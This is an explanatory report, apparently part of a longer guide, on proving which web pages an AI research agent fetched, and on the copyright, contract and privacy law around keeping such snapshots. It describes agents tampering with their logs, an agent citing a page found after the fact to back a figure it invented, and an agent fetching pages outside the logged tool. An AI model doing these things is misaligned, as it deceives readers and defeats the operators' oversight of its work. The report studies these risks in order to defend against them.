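The case for a notary is much stronger when the operator would gain from a false quotation and no outside party can fetch the page. For example, an agent might report the price a supplier quoted in a customer's account, and the customer might later rely on that report in a dispute with the supplier. No archive has the page, and the supplier can change it. Using a notary is justified in this situation even though it requires several seconds and 30 MB, and the operator can hide the login details. An attested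 fetcher is better for public figures that change by the minute, such as exchange rates, because it is faster and nothing needs to be hidden.

Nobody can notarise a connection after it has closed, so an operator has to decide before the fetch whether a page needs proof. The practical course is to list the sensitive sites in advance, send only requests to those sites through a notary or an attested fetcher, and give the model the text from that same visit.

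## Could the agent or its operator alter the record?

An agent can't rewrite the record of its research if a separate program writes that record and the agent has no access to the file. The operator controls both the program and the file, so a reader who doubts the operator can only check the record against a hash or copy that someone else has kept since the day of the fetch. This doesn't help with a page the operator never logged, because there is no hash to check.

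### Who could change what

| Party | What it could gain | What it could do | Basic safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | An unsupported claim looks sourced | Edit or invent a record, or look for a supporting page after writing the claim | The fetching tool writes the record |
| Operator | An error or an unwelcome source stays hidden | Change, delete, omit or backdate any entry | Somebody else holds a hash from the time of the fetch |
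| Tool provider | A stale or badly extracted copy goes unnoticed | Return the wrong text or the wrong retrieval time | A second fetch by another route |
| Custodian | A complaint or a quarrel goes away | Change or delete copies | A hash and a second copy held elsewhere |

Hashes don't protect against a rented fetching tool that labels an old copy of a page as fresh, because the operator computes them after the tool has made the mistake. The operator can catch some of these cases by refetching a sample of pages with its own program.

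Whoever keeps the copies can alter them, as archive.today did. A reader who holds a hash of the original could detect the change, but only a second copy can replace a deleted one.

### Keeping the agent away from its own record

Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describes a simple way to divide the work:

1. The model asks for a tool, such as one that fetches the fares page.
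2. The software around the model runs the tool and stores a receipt with the time, hashes of the request and the result, and a code computed with a secret key.
3. The model gets the result and the receipt's identifier, but not the key.
4. When the model cites the result in its answer, the software looks up the receipt.

If a model invents a fetch, there is no receipt for it, and the model can't make one without the key. Basu tested the design on 1,800 artificial answers, 1,200 of which contained a planted error. The design caught 94.2% of references to tool calls that had never happened. Real models may make errors that are harder to spot than the planted ones.

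Basu states that the code also protects the number of results a tool returned, but the published formula leaves that number out. Someone who could edit the receipt could therefore change that number without invalidating the code. An operator should check that its own codes and hashes cover every field that matters, including the address and the time.

Access rights matter at least as much as the design of the receipt. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with logs in July 2026 and changed some they could reach, although investigators did not see them edit the source of their transcripts. An operator should store the record under an account that the agent can't use, preferably on another machine. The operator should also block other routes to the web, because an agent that can run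 its own programs might download a page without the fetching tool, leaving no entry in the log.

An agent can also mislead readers without touching the record. Suppose it writes at 09:10 that a single ticket costs 2.40, a figure from its training data, and then searches until it finds a page with that price. The snapshot is real and the passage supports the claim. Careful writers also look for sources after drafting to check their work, but the agent may pass over pages that give a different price. The operator can make the order visible by logging a hash of each draft alongside the fetches. If a draft containing the figure was logged before the fetch, that would show that the agent did not get the figure from the page it cites.

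### Chaining the log entries

Suppose the transit company has a separate page for each kind of ticket, and the agent reads three of them on 3 March. The page for single tickets shows 2.60, but the agent reports 2.40. A reader complains in May, and the operator wants to change the log to match the report.

In a hash chain, the hash of each entry also covers the hash before it. With the toy hash that adds up the characters' ASCII numbers, each chain value is the entry's own sum plus the previous chain value:

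| Entry | Ticket | Price in the log | Toy hash | Chain value | Chain value if the operator changes 2.60 to 2.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | 6.80 | 204 | 204 | 204 |
| 2 | Single | 2.60 | 198 | 402 | 400 |
| 3 | Child | 1.30 | 194 | 596 | 594 |

(A real entry would also include the address, the time and a hash of the whole page.)

If the operator changes only the price, a checker calculates 400 where the log has 402. But the operator can also recalculate the last two values, which makes the forged chain as consistent as the original. The forgery fails only if somebody else wrote down 596 in March. That number protects all three entries, since deleting the second, for example, would change it to 398.

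The easiest way to give the number to an outsider is to print it in the report. A reader who kept the report from 3 March would then have the number, although other people would have to trust that the reader hadn't edited the report. A log that never leaves the operator's systems is much weaker. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that even an append-only log, which accepts new entries but no changes to old ones, requires trust in the operator if the operator runs it.

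### Signatures and secret keys

The operator can sign the value 596 with its private key. A custodian or intruder who lacks the key then can't replace the log unnoticed. If the operator gave the reader the signed value in March, it also can't deny having signed it. But the operator still has the key in May, so it can sign 594, date the signature 3 March and claim that 594 was the log's value all along. A reader who never received the original signature can't disprove this.

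Some logs use an HMAC, a code made and checked with the same secret key, instead of a digital signature. An operator who has the key can change the log and compute a new code that passes the check. In a toy version with a key of 1,000, the code for the original log is 1,596. In May the operator changes the price and computes a new code, 1,594, for the altered log.

The reader needs the operator's secret key to check a message authentication code, but once both have the key, either could have made a valid code. With a digital signature, the reader can check the log without being able to forge it, so a signature already handed over remains evidence against the operator if the log is later changed.

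Basu's receipts and Bernstein's audit log both use HMACs, which protect the log from an agent that doesn't have the key. However, *Notarized Agents* objects that receipts like Basu's don't protect against the operator.

An older method by Schneier and Kelsey protects entries written before an intruder breaks in, according to *NovaFabric* (2026), a paper on evidence from agents' runs. The software replaces the key after each entry and deletes the old one, so the intruder finds only the latest key. This doesn't stop the operator from altering entries either, because an operator that secretly kept the first key could work out all the later ones.

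### Timestamps and public logs

The operator can request a trusted timestamp for the chain's last value under the RFC 3161 standard. According to PageCrawl, a company that archives web pages for its customers, a checker can use standard software to read the time, the name of the timestamping service and the hash from the timestamp.

The operator can no longer make a new log in May and pass it off as one from March, because the service won't issue a timestamp for a past date. One timestamp covers all three entries, but an operator that waits until midnight to request it still has all day to change what it logged in the morning.

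An operator that plans ahead can still cheat. On 3 March it could make two logs, one ending in 596 and the other in 594, and get a timestamp for each. In May it could show whichever log suits it. The reader won't learn about the other, because the timestamping service doesn't have to publish what it signs. But the operator has to guess in March which price somebody will dispute.

A public append-only log makes the second version visible. Certificate Transparency, a system of such logs, records the certificates that websites use to identify themselves. An operator could use the same method for its fetches:

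1. It combines the day's entries in a Merkle tree, the structure that can also prove that one line belongs to a page, and gets a single hash, the root.
2. It publishes the root under its own name in the public log.
3. The public log adds the root to a larger tree and regularly signs the root of that tree.
4. In May the operator shows the reader the disputed entry and the few hashes that connect it to the published root.

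The last step takes about 20 hashes (640 bytes), even if the operator made a million entries that day. With a chain, the checker would have to work through every later entry. The checker can also use the public log to verify that today's tree still contains everything in last week's.

If the operator publishes two roots for 3 March, anyone can see both. But publishing two counts against the operator only if it had announced in advance that it would publish one root a day under one name.

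Whoever runs the public log could show the reader one version and everyone else another. According to *NovaFabric*, the designers of Certificate Transparency recognised this risk but left the defence to later work. Other researchers then proposed that several independent witnesses sign each version of the log before anyone accepts it, and *NovaFabric* uses this method.

Each row of the table adds one defence to those above it.

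| Defence | Forgery it stops | Forgery that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Hash chain, with the last value held by a reader | Changing or deleting an entry later | Any change, if the dispute involves people who don't have the value |
| Operator's signature | Replacement of the log by somebody without the key | A new log that the operator signs in May |
| Trusted timestamp | A log made in May and dated March | Two logs made in March, of which the operator shows one |
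| Root in a public log with witnesses | Hiding the second log | An entry that was false from the start, or a page that the operator never logged |

The operator's software could write a false entry into the log at the moment of the fetch, for example by recording 2.40 when the website sent a different figure. Detecting that requires evidence of what the website sent, for example from a notary.

### Signed WACZ files

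Webrecorder's *WACZ Signing and Verification* applies signatures and timestamps to WACZ packages. The signature covers the hash of the package's manifest and therefore every file inside. The specification allows two kinds:

- An anonymous signature comes with a public key but no name. The reader has to find out in some other way whose key it is. ArchiveWeb.page, the browser extension, uses this kind.
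- A domain signature uses a key that has an ordinary website certificate, so the reader can see which website's owner signed the package. An RFC 3161 service then timestamps the signature. A checker should reject the package if its stated creation time is more than ten minutes from the timestamp.

The ten-minute rule applies only to the package. An operator could invent a page record in May, date it 3 March and sign the package with the correct May date, and the package would still pass. A checker should also compare the package's timestamp with the dates of the records inside.

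Each package can contain only one signature, so an outside witness that also wants to sign the operator's package has to store its signature in a separate file. Webrecorder says the reader still has to trust the program that made the capture, and possibly the outside observer that signed it.

The specification is labelled a working draft. Signature checking in py-wacz, a tool for making and checking WACZ files, is alpha-quality and subject to change, according to the tool's PyPI page. Some organisations have adopted the specification anyway. The Harvard Library Innovation Lab offers a smaller signing library based on it, and PageCrawl includes signed captures in one of its paid plans.

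### Proposed standards for agents' logs

*An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) describes a general design for services that keep verifiable public records of signed statements. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, published it in June 2026. The design is intended for supply chains, but an operator could use such a service to publish the roots of its logs.

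The proposals written specifically for agents are less advanced. They are Internet-Drafts, which are valid for at most six months and count only as work in progress:

- Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, proposes a common log format with a hash chain. Signatures are optional, so an operator could follow the format and still be able to rewrite its whole log. The draft expires in February 2027.
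- xkumakichi (2026), in *Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)*, proposes that agents produce a signed receipt for every tool call, with an optional second signature from the caller. It expires in December 2026.
- Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, combine evidence about the system that wrote a record with the public records described above. It expires in November 2026.
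- A profile submitted to the IETF in April 2026 goes furthest on paper. It asks for records in independent custody and for a way to detect omissions.

An IETF working group has also taken up a draft on agents' identities. According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026), the draft requires tamper-evident audit records, but its minimum fields include only the requested action, not details such as an email's recipient. When an agent fetches a page, the equivalent detail would be the web address, and an entry that lacks it is useless for checking a citation.

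The difficulty is finding somebody other than the operator to sign the record. None of the seven related systems that *Notarized Agents* compares leaves the signing to the service that receives the agent's request. The paper proposes a design that does, but reported that no service had adopted it. Signing takes little computing power. The paper measured about 0.45 milliseconds on a laptop to create a signed and encrypted receipt of 467 bytes, not counting the time to send it to a public log.

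### Pages that never reach the log

An operator gains nothing by leaving a cited page out of the log, because the reader will notice a citation without a snapshot. But the operator may benefit from leaving out an uncited page. Suppose the fares page lists a single ticket at 2.40, but the agent also opened a notice from the transit company saying the price is now 2.60. Neither the report nor the log mentions the notice.

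A proof by Zhao shows why a better hash can't reveal pages missing from the log. On 3 March, the agent may have read only three pages, or it may also have read the notice. If the operator didn't log the notice, the log is the same in both cases, and so are its hashes, signatures and timestamps. A check that uses only this log must give the same result in both cases, so it can't establish that the log is complete. An auditor needs a record that somebody else wrote, and should compare the two to find pages the operator omitted and pages that appear only in the operator's log, which may be invented.

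In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this with coding agents. They modified the software that ran one agent so that its log omitted one of the model's replies in 14 runs and included an invented sentence in another 14. The log's hash chain still passed the check in all 28 runs, but a record kept outside that software revealed every alteration.

Omissions also happen by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, dropped some of the model's replies from its log in 19 of 28 unmodified runs. None of the 16 agent frameworks the researchers examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

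In the most careful test, Dai and colleagues fixed the comparison rules before the runs began. Comparing the logs with the outside record revealed 64 of 66 alterations and wrongly flagged none of the 84 unaltered logs. They had adjusted the rules beforehand because an earlier version wrongly flagged 37 of 115 unaltered logs. The tasks lasted at most seven minutes and involved code, so the results may not apply to long research tasks with hundreds of web pages.

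Where the outside record is made also matters. When the researchers had the software falsify a test result before passing it to the model, the record of the model's messages contained the false result too. Only a separate record of the programs that had run showed that the result was false. Similarly, if an operator's fetching tool changed 2.60 to 2.40 before the model read the page, a copy of the model's input would show 2.40, and only a record of the web traffic could show the original 2.60.

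### Partial answers to omission

**Sequence numbers** are the simplest precaution. If each entry has a number and the log ends with a total, a reader can tell whether an entry or the end of the log is missing. But if the operator leaves out a page before numbering the entries, there is no gap to notice. The numbers are more useful if the provider of the fetching tool assigns them, because omitting an entry then leaves a gap.

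**A proxy run by somebody else** can record all the traffic that leaves the agent's machine. Dai and colleagues confined their agents to a network whose only exit was the logging proxy, and no other connection succeeded in 84 runs. However, a proxy that can't decrypt an encrypted connection records only which website the agent contacted, not which page it opened, so its record wouldn't distinguish the notice from the fares page if both were on the company's website. A proxy that decrypts the traffic can record everything in it, including passwords. Neither kind records a page that the operator fetches on another machine and passes to the agent later.

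**The model provider's records** are the most promising source, because a page can't influence the agent's answer unless its text, or a summary of it, reaches the model. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's stored copies of 708 model calls, and each one matched their own record exactly. They looked up each copy by its call's identifier, so an auditor would need the provider's complete list of calls to find any that the operator hadn't disclosed. OpenAI keeps its logs for 30 days, so they would be gone before the complaint in May. If the operator runs its own model, there are no independent provider records to check.

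The transit company's server log could also show that somebody requested the notice, but the company has little reason to share the log. If the agent's tool used a cached copy, there may have been no request that day.

**Random audits** make routine cheating risky without a check of every report. If an operator omits pages from a share *p* of its reports and an auditor examines *n* reports at random, the chance of finding at least one such report is:

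1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If an operator cheats in 1% of its reports, auditing 100 reports gives a 63% chance of discovering it, and auditing 300 gives a 95% chance. If it cheats in only 0.1% of its reports, auditing 300 gives a 26% chance. These figures assume that the auditor recognises an omission, which again requires an outside record. The auditor should pick the reports only after the operator has published the day's root; otherwise the operator could correct the selected logs first.

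## Do copyright and contracts allow the copying?

Courts have ruled on search engines' caches, scanned books and AI-written summaries, but apparently never on copies an operator keeps for checking its agent's citations. Copyright barely restricts storing the text of the fares page, because nobody owns a fact such as a price. An operator that keeps a private copy of a paywalled newspaper article has a reasonable legal argument in the United States and a weaker one in the European Union and the United Kingdom. Contracts can forbid copying even where copyright law allows it.

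### Four acts, two pages

Copyright gives an owner control over certain acts, chiefly copying a work and distributing or showing it to the public. A snapshot system fetches a page, which creates a brief copy in memory, and then stores a copy. Its operator may show that copy to someone checking a citation, or publish it for anyone to open. The law treats these four acts differently, and permission for one doesn't extend to the next.

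| Act | Bus-fares page | Article behind a paywall |
|---|---|---|
| Fetching | Little risk under copyright, though the site's terms may forbid automated visits | Depends on a subscription and its terms. Bypassing the paywall can be unlawful in itself |
| Keeping a private copy | Little risk for the text, more for pictures and design | Copies a whole protected work, so the operator needs an exception |
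| Showing it to one checker | As for keeping | Easier to defend for the cited passage than for the full article |
| Publishing it | Little risk for the text, more for a full capture | The riskiest act, since readers could skip the subscription |

The US Copyright Office states that copyright "does not protect facts", although it may protect the way somebody expresses them, according to a CNET report that SoylentNews reposted. Storing the text "Single ticket 2.40" therefore carries far less legal risk for an operator than storing a screenshot that includes the transit company's photographs. European law also protects some databases, but only if the maker invested substantially in collecting the data. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in 2004 that money spent on creating data doesn't count, so a company that sets its own fares would struggle to claim this protection.

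### Fair use in the United States

American law permits some copying without the owner's permission as fair use. Courts weigh four factors, which National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training* lists. For a stored newspaper article, they might come out as follows:

1. **Purpose and character of the use.** The operator keeps the article as evidence, not as something to read, which helps its case. Selling the reports counts against it.
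2. **Nature of the work.** The article is published and mostly factual, which favours the operator a little.
3. **Amount taken.** The operator copies the whole article, so it has to explain why a passage wouldn't do.
4. **Effect on the market.** A locked copy hardly replaces a subscription, but a copy that every reader can open might.

*Field v. Google*, a 2006 ruling by a federal trial court in Nevada, is the closest case to copying pages for verification. Google's search results linked to cached copies of web pages, and the writer Blake Field sued over copies of 51 of his works. The court found for Google on several grounds, including fair use. It noted that cached copies let people read pages that no longer open and see how pages have changed, and readers want snapshots for the same reasons. But Field had put his works online for free and knew that a line of code would have kept them out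 of the cache, so the ruling supports a snapshot of the fares page much better than one of a paywalled article. Google also kept each copy for only about 14 to 20 days. Other courts don't have to follow a trial court's ruling.

In *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), a federal appeals court in New York allowed Google to keep complete scans of millions of books, which the public could search but not read in full. Google showed only snippets of about an eighth of a page and permanently withheld parts of each book. The court accepted the complete copying because the search needed it and the snippets didn't replace the books. It also considered how well Google protected the scans from hackers. An operator's archive would be similar if it kept the full text locked and showed a checker only the cited passage and its surroundings. It would be less similar if the operator had to show the whole article,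 for example to support a claim that the article doesn't mention something.

The same appeals court ruled against the Internet Archive in *Hachette v. Internet Archive* (2024). The archive had scanned printed books and lent out the scans, normally to one borrower at a time for each printed copy. The court found that the scans served the same purpose as the publishers' own e-books and could replace them. Publishers could raise the same objection to an operator that lets all its customers open a stored article.

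That case didn't concern the Wayback Machine, so it leaves open whether saving web pages is fair use. In a post reprinted as Techdirt's *Blocking The Internet Archive Won’t Stop AI* (2026), EFF relies on the Google Books ruling to argue that the principles protecting search engines must also protect archives. The comparison is imperfect, because the Wayback Machine displays whole pages and Google's book search did not.

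ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, trained an AI legal search engine on about 25,000 memos, many of them built from Westlaw headnotes, which are Thomson Reuters' short summaries of points of law. In the newest appeals ruling, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), the Third Circuit in Philadelphia held that this was not fair use.

ROSS argued that courts allow copying entire works to build a search tool. According to National Law Review, the Third Circuit replied that this holds only if the tool has a different function from the original and may even steer users towards it. A snapshot meets that test fairly easily, since it serves as evidence and the report links to the original page.

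The court's views on necessity are harder for an operator to satisfy. ROSS could have used free court opinions but chose the headnotes because that was easier, and the court did not accept that as a justification. An operator that stores whole articles only because selecting passages takes more work could lose on this point. Its better argument is that a checker needs the surrounding text, because a misreading can be hard to spot from a short passage.

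The court also counted harm to a growing market for licensing headnotes as AI training data. Publishers could similarly point to the licences they sell for AI search. But ROSS's tool didn't generate text, and the court left open the broader questions about training generative AI, according to National Law Review's *Headnote to Self*.

### The library exception and the rule on access controls

Section 108 of the US Copyright Act lets libraries and archives make certain copies without permission. The institution must not seek commercial advantage, and it must open its collections to the public or to outside researchers. It may make up to three copies of a published work to replace one that is damaged, lost or in an obsolete format, if a reasonable search finds no unused replacement at a fair price. It may not make a digital replacement available to the public outside its premises.

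Congress wrote the Section 108 rules for items that a library already holds, and a live web page usually isn't one. A company that runs an agent doesn't qualify under the rules. But Section 108 preserves fair use, so a library that stores snapshots can still argue that its copying is fair.

Section 1201 prohibits bypassing a technical measure that effectively controls access to a protected work. An agent that logs in with a valid subscription hasn't bypassed the paywall, although the subscription may forbid automated reading. If the agent poses as a search engine's crawler to get the full article for free, the publisher has a much better case that it bypassed the paywall. Courts disagree about whether bypassing an access control for an otherwise lawful purpose violates the section, so an operator can't count on fair use as a defence.

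A robots.txt file probably isn't such a lock. In December 2025 a federal judge in New York dismissed the publisher Ziff Davis's claim that OpenAI had broken section 1201 by ignoring one. The judge compared the file to a sign asking visitors to keep off the grass.

### American lawsuits over AI search

Most of these lawsuits concern the answers that an AI service shows its users. *The Missing Fair Use Argument in the Copyright Battle Over AI Summaries* (Diab, 2026) reported in February that courts had ruled on motions to dismiss in three cases, with mixed results, and that none had yet decided whether AI summaries are fair use.

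In April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein dismissed a claim by the Center for Investigative Reporting over summaries from ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, because he found the summaries too different from the articles in style, length and arrangement to infringe. In November 2025 another judge of the same court let publishers pursue a claim over summaries by Cohere, a company that sells AI systems to businesses.

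A ruling that paraphrases are lawful would help an operator publish its agent's reports, but it would do little to justify the snapshots, which are word-for-word copies. According to Diab, the publishers suing Cohere and the AI search company Perplexity also object to the copying of articles into the databases the services draw their answers from. That claim bears more directly on snapshots, because an operator's store of them would contain much the same material, though for another purpose.

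Several of these disputes were still open in the second half of 2026:

- CNN sued Perplexity in May over more than 17,000 stories, videos and images, as Varona (2026), in *CNN Accuses AI Co. Perplexity Of 'Free Riding' On Reporting*, reports. In August Perplexity asked the judge to cut the case down, arguing that it isn't liable for automated answers to users' prompts, according to Varona (2026), in *AI Co. Perplexity Moves To Trim CNN Infringement Suit*.
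- The New York Times and the Chicago Tribune opposed a similar request in May. They argued that Perplexity can't blame users for the output of a system it built itself, according to Moreno (2026), in *NYT, Tribune Say Perplexity Can't Fault Users For Bot Outputs*.
- In the publishers' case against OpenAI, which covers 10.8 million works, the parties were still waiting for a ruling on fair use on 2 November, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

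Even if courts accept Perplexity's argument about prompts, it may not protect a snapshot system, because the user only asks for an answer and the operator decides to store every page.

### The European case about a chatbot and press articles

*Like Company v Google Ireland* is the Court of Justice's first generative AI case. Like Company runs Hungarian websites, one of which reported that a singer wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. A user asked Google's chatbot Gemini to summarise the article. According to *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026), Gemini described a 25-metre pool and public criticism, neither of which was in the article. Like Company relies on a special right that press publishers have over online uses of their publications. The right lasts for two years and doesn't cover very short extracts.

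Advocate General Szpunar advised the Court on the case on 3 November (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). The judges don't have to follow such opinions but usually do, and they should rule in the coming months (Landauro and Foo, *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach*, 2026).

According to Hannes Snellman's *AI And Copyright* (2026), a law firm's summary, Szpunar thinks the exception for text and data mining doesn't cover the technical copies that a chatbot makes when it retrieves an article. The exception for temporary copies may cover them, provided that the chatbot had lawful access to the article and makes lawful use of it. A chatbot doesn't have lawful access if it gets around a paywall or an effective block on bots, and its use isn't lawful if its answer follows the article's expression so closely that nobody needs to read the original.

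Google argued that publishers who put articles online for free implicitly allow chatbots to use them. Szpunar rejects this argument. His view conflicts with *Field v. Google*, where the court found an implied licence partly because Field could have opted out.

### Which European exception could cover a stored copy?

The European Union has no general fair-use rule, so an operator has to find a specific exception that covers the copying. The table lists the main exceptions that might apply, from Directive 2001/29 and Directive 2019/790, which added the rules on text and data mining. National versions differ in detail.

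| Exception | Who can use it | How long a copy may last | Does it fit a snapshot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary copies | Anyone, for a lawful use | Only as long as the technical process needs it | It may cover the fetch, but hardly a stored copy |
| Mining for scientific research (Article 3) | Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions with lawful access | As long as the research needs it, including verification of results | Good fit for a university's research agent |
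| Mining for any purpose (Article 4) | Anyone with lawful access, unless the owner has reserved the right | As long as the mining needs it | Doubtful |
| Quotation | Anyone who names the source and quotes no more than the purpose requires | No fixed limit | Good fit for a passage, poor fit for a whole article |

In *Infopaq* (2009), the Court of Justice held that a copy counts as temporary only if software deletes it automatically, without a person having to decide. A printed extract of only 11 words didn't qualify. A snapshot that an operator keeps for months is even further from being a temporary copy.

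Article 4 may offer a better argument, but only for temporary copies. Mondaq's *Text and Data Mining for AI Training* notes that the directive defines mining as any automated technique for analysing text and data to generate information. A program that compares each claim in a report with the stored page arguably fits that definition. The operator could then keep the page until the program had finished, but not for a reader who might complain years later. Szpunar's view that the mining exception doesn't cover a chatbot's retrieval weakens the argument, since a research agent retrieves pages in much the same way.

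Publishers can also opt out of Article 4. Gauci's *AI and the Redefinition of Law in Code* explains that the exception applies only if the owner has not expressly reserved the right "in an appropriate manner". The directive gives machine-readable notices as an example for online content, but doesn't settle which formats count. Szpunar's reasoning supports reservations written in ordinary language in a website's terms, according to the European Publishers Council's *AI Cannot Build Its News Services at Journalism’s Expense* (2026). Neither a reservation nor a contract can override Article 3.

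The quotation exception suits the text that a reader sees. The Court held in *Spiegel Online* (2019) that a quotation can be a link to a separate downloadable file. The person quoting must connect the material closely with their own statements and use no more than they need. A link from a claim to the cited passage could meet these conditions, but a link to the complete article would be much harder to justify, particularly if readers normally pay for it.

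Showing a stored page to a court is easier to justify. In 2020 the Court held that emailing a Swedish court a copy of a web page containing a protected photograph wasn't a communication to the public, because only a limited group of court staff received it. The same reasoning might apply to an independent auditor, who also differs from the general public, but the Court didn't say how far it extends beyond courts. The ruling also concerned the right to communicate a work, not the right to copy it.

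### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom never adopted Directive 2019/790. Its text and data mining exception covers only non-commercial research by people with lawful access to the work, and it forbids passing the copy to anyone else without the owner's permission. A British university could use the exception to analyse stored articles but not to send them to an outside checker, and a company that sells reports couldn't use it at all.

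British law also permits quotation if the work is already public, the use is fair, the quotation is no longer than necessary and the source is named where practicable. Contract terms can't remove this right. As in the European Union, the right is a much stronger basis for keeping a cited passage with some context than for archiving full articles.

### A second store of publishers' work

Publishers have reason to worry about snapshots even if readers never see them. A collection made for checking citations could be stolen, or used later to train a model or answer new questions without another visit to the website. Publishers already have trouble enforcing their limits on crawlers. The share of AI crawlers that bypass paywalls and blocks rose from 3.3% to 12.9% in six months, according to an Open Markets Institute report described in the CNET article on SoylentNews.

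The case for verification copies is strongest when they have no other use. An operator can keep them in a separate store, bar its agents and training systems from reading it, log each time somebody opens a page, and delete each page when the report that cites it expires. Once the store starts supplying text for new reports, it becomes an ordinary cache and the operator loses its best fair use argument.

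Publishers could also benefit from these records. The European Publishers Council complains that its members can't establish whether and how AI services have used their journalism, and demands traceability. In *Like Company*, the parties had only Gemini's answer to argue from, and Szpunar could only presume that Gemini had used the publisher's articles. A record of the text Gemini received would have shown whether it had. A hash-only log might often be enough for this purpose.

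### What Google's terms allow its customers to store

An operator that rents a search tool also has to follow the provider's terms, even when the result is a fact that copyright doesn't protect. For example, Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* sets precise limits on grounding, which is Google's name for supplying a model with search results or other outside material. It calls the answers Google's models generate this way "Grounded Results."

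A 2024 edition of Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* barred customers from storing, caching, copying or analysing these results, apart from listed exceptions. Google has since revised its terms, and operators have to follow the edition that applies to their account. The table gives the limits in published editions, including the service terms quoted in Kakei's developer notes, *Grounding with Google Searchの再整理*, and Google Cloud's archived terms for Google Maps.

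| Material | Who stores it | Limit | Permitted purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of a search-grounded answer that the customer displayed, without its links | Customer | 30 days | Evaluating and improving how the answer is displayed |
| The same text in a user's chat history | Customer | 6 months | Letting that user view the history |
| Text from Google Maps returned with an answer | Customer | 30 days | Improving the display, or keeping the text in the model's context |
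| Prompts, context and output | Google | 30 days | Producing the results, and debugging and testing |

Checking citations is not one of these purposes. The chat history comes closest, but it is only for the user who asked the question. The exclusion of links is an even bigger obstacle, because an answer stored without its links has no citations to check. A program that compares stored answers with their sources might also violate the 2024 edition's ban on analysing results.

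These limits apply only to what Google returns. If the operator's own software fetches the fares page, the copy comes from the transit company. The operator should still check whether the search provider restricts automated visits to links from its results. Other providers set their own rules, and a plan that lets customers show results to users may not let them archive those results.

### Site terms and robots.txt

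A website's terms bind people who have agreed to them. Somebody who ticks a box accepting the terms when buying a newspaper subscription has clearly agreed, so a term against automated copying can apply to an agent that uses the account. A link to the terms at the bottom of a page is much weaker evidence of agreement. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), a federal appeals court in California refused to enforce such terms against a customer who had no clear notice of them. In *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024), a trial court held that the terms of Facebook and Instagram didn't forbid a company from collecting public data without logging in.

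Agents complicate this because they can click "I agree" themselves. Most American states have adopted a model law under which a program can form a contract even if no person has read the terms. Whether the agreement binds the operator, the user or both may depend on whose account the agent used and what each had authorised it to do.

Some contract claims fail in the United States because they only repeat copyright law. In 2022 a federal appeals court rejected for this reason a claim by the lyrics website Genius that Google had breached its terms, which forbade copying. European law gives websites more power to restrict copying by contract. In *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015), the Court of Justice held that a database's owner may limit its use by contract even if neither copyright nor the database right protects it. If the agent's operator has accepted the transit company's terms, a ban on storing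 fares could therefore bind the operator, even though people who haven't accepted them may copy the prices.

Nobody has to agree to a robots.txt file, so ignoring one doesn't by itself break a contract. The technical standard for these files also states that their rules are not a form of access authorisation. In the European Union, however, the file may express a publisher's reservation of mining rights. If it does, the Article 4 exception no longer applies to anyone, including operators that never read the file. An operator can also have a contractual duty to follow the file if it has promised a search provider or a publisher that it will.

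## What do privacy, record-keeping and evidence rules require?

European privacy law gives an operator reasons to delete snapshots that name people, while financial rules and court orders can require it to keep those same snapshots. If one of them is in dispute, the operator can usually keep it under restricted access until the dispute ends. American courts accept snapshots as evidence fairly readily when someone who knows the capture system vouches for it, but accepting a snapshot doesn't establish that the page's claims were true.

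### Personal data in snapshots and queries

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable living person, even if it is already public. It doesn't cover the line "Single ticket 2.40" on a fares page, but the same page may give an employee's name and phone number. A news article may describe somebody's illness or criminal conviction, and the GDPR has stricter rules for both.

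Queries logged with the pages are often more sensitive than the pages themselves. A search for "can my employer dismiss me for epilepsy" probably reveals something about the user. A search for a named person's bankruptcy is information about that person, even if the agent finds nothing. An operator that deletes a page but keeps the queries that led to it may therefore still hold much of the same personal data.

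The GDPR puts the main duties on the controller, whoever decides why and how to use the data. For a public research service this is normally the operator. Four duties matter most for snapshots:

- **Legal basis.** The operator needs one of the GDPR's permitted grounds. The likeliest is a legitimate interest in checking citations, which the operator has to weigh against the interests of the people named.
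- **Purpose.** The operator has to define the purpose in advance and can't later use the store for something incompatible, such as building profiles of people.
- **Minimisation.** It may keep only what the purpose requires. A cited page is easier to justify than one the agent read and ignored, although an auditor looking for omissions would want both.
- **Storage limits.** It has to delete the data, or make it anonymous, once the purpose is achieved. Keeping a snapshot for as long as the report is in use is defensible, but keeping it forever "just in case" is not.

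A person can ask for erasure when the operator no longer needs the data, or when the person objects and the operator has no overriding reason to keep it. Exceptions cover freedom of expression, duties under EU or national law, some archiving and research, and legal claims. Each exception applies only as far as the operator needs the data for that purpose. The archiving exception requires a public interest, so a company's private store of snapshots is unlikely to qualify.

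Privacy rules outside Europe can be looser. California's law, for example, gives residents a right to have their data deleted but largely excludes publicly available information.

### Is a hash still personal data?

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, says in its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) that a hash of personal data is generally personal data too, even if the operator mixed in a secret random value. Deleting a page but keeping its hash therefore doesn't by itself take the operator outside the GDPR.

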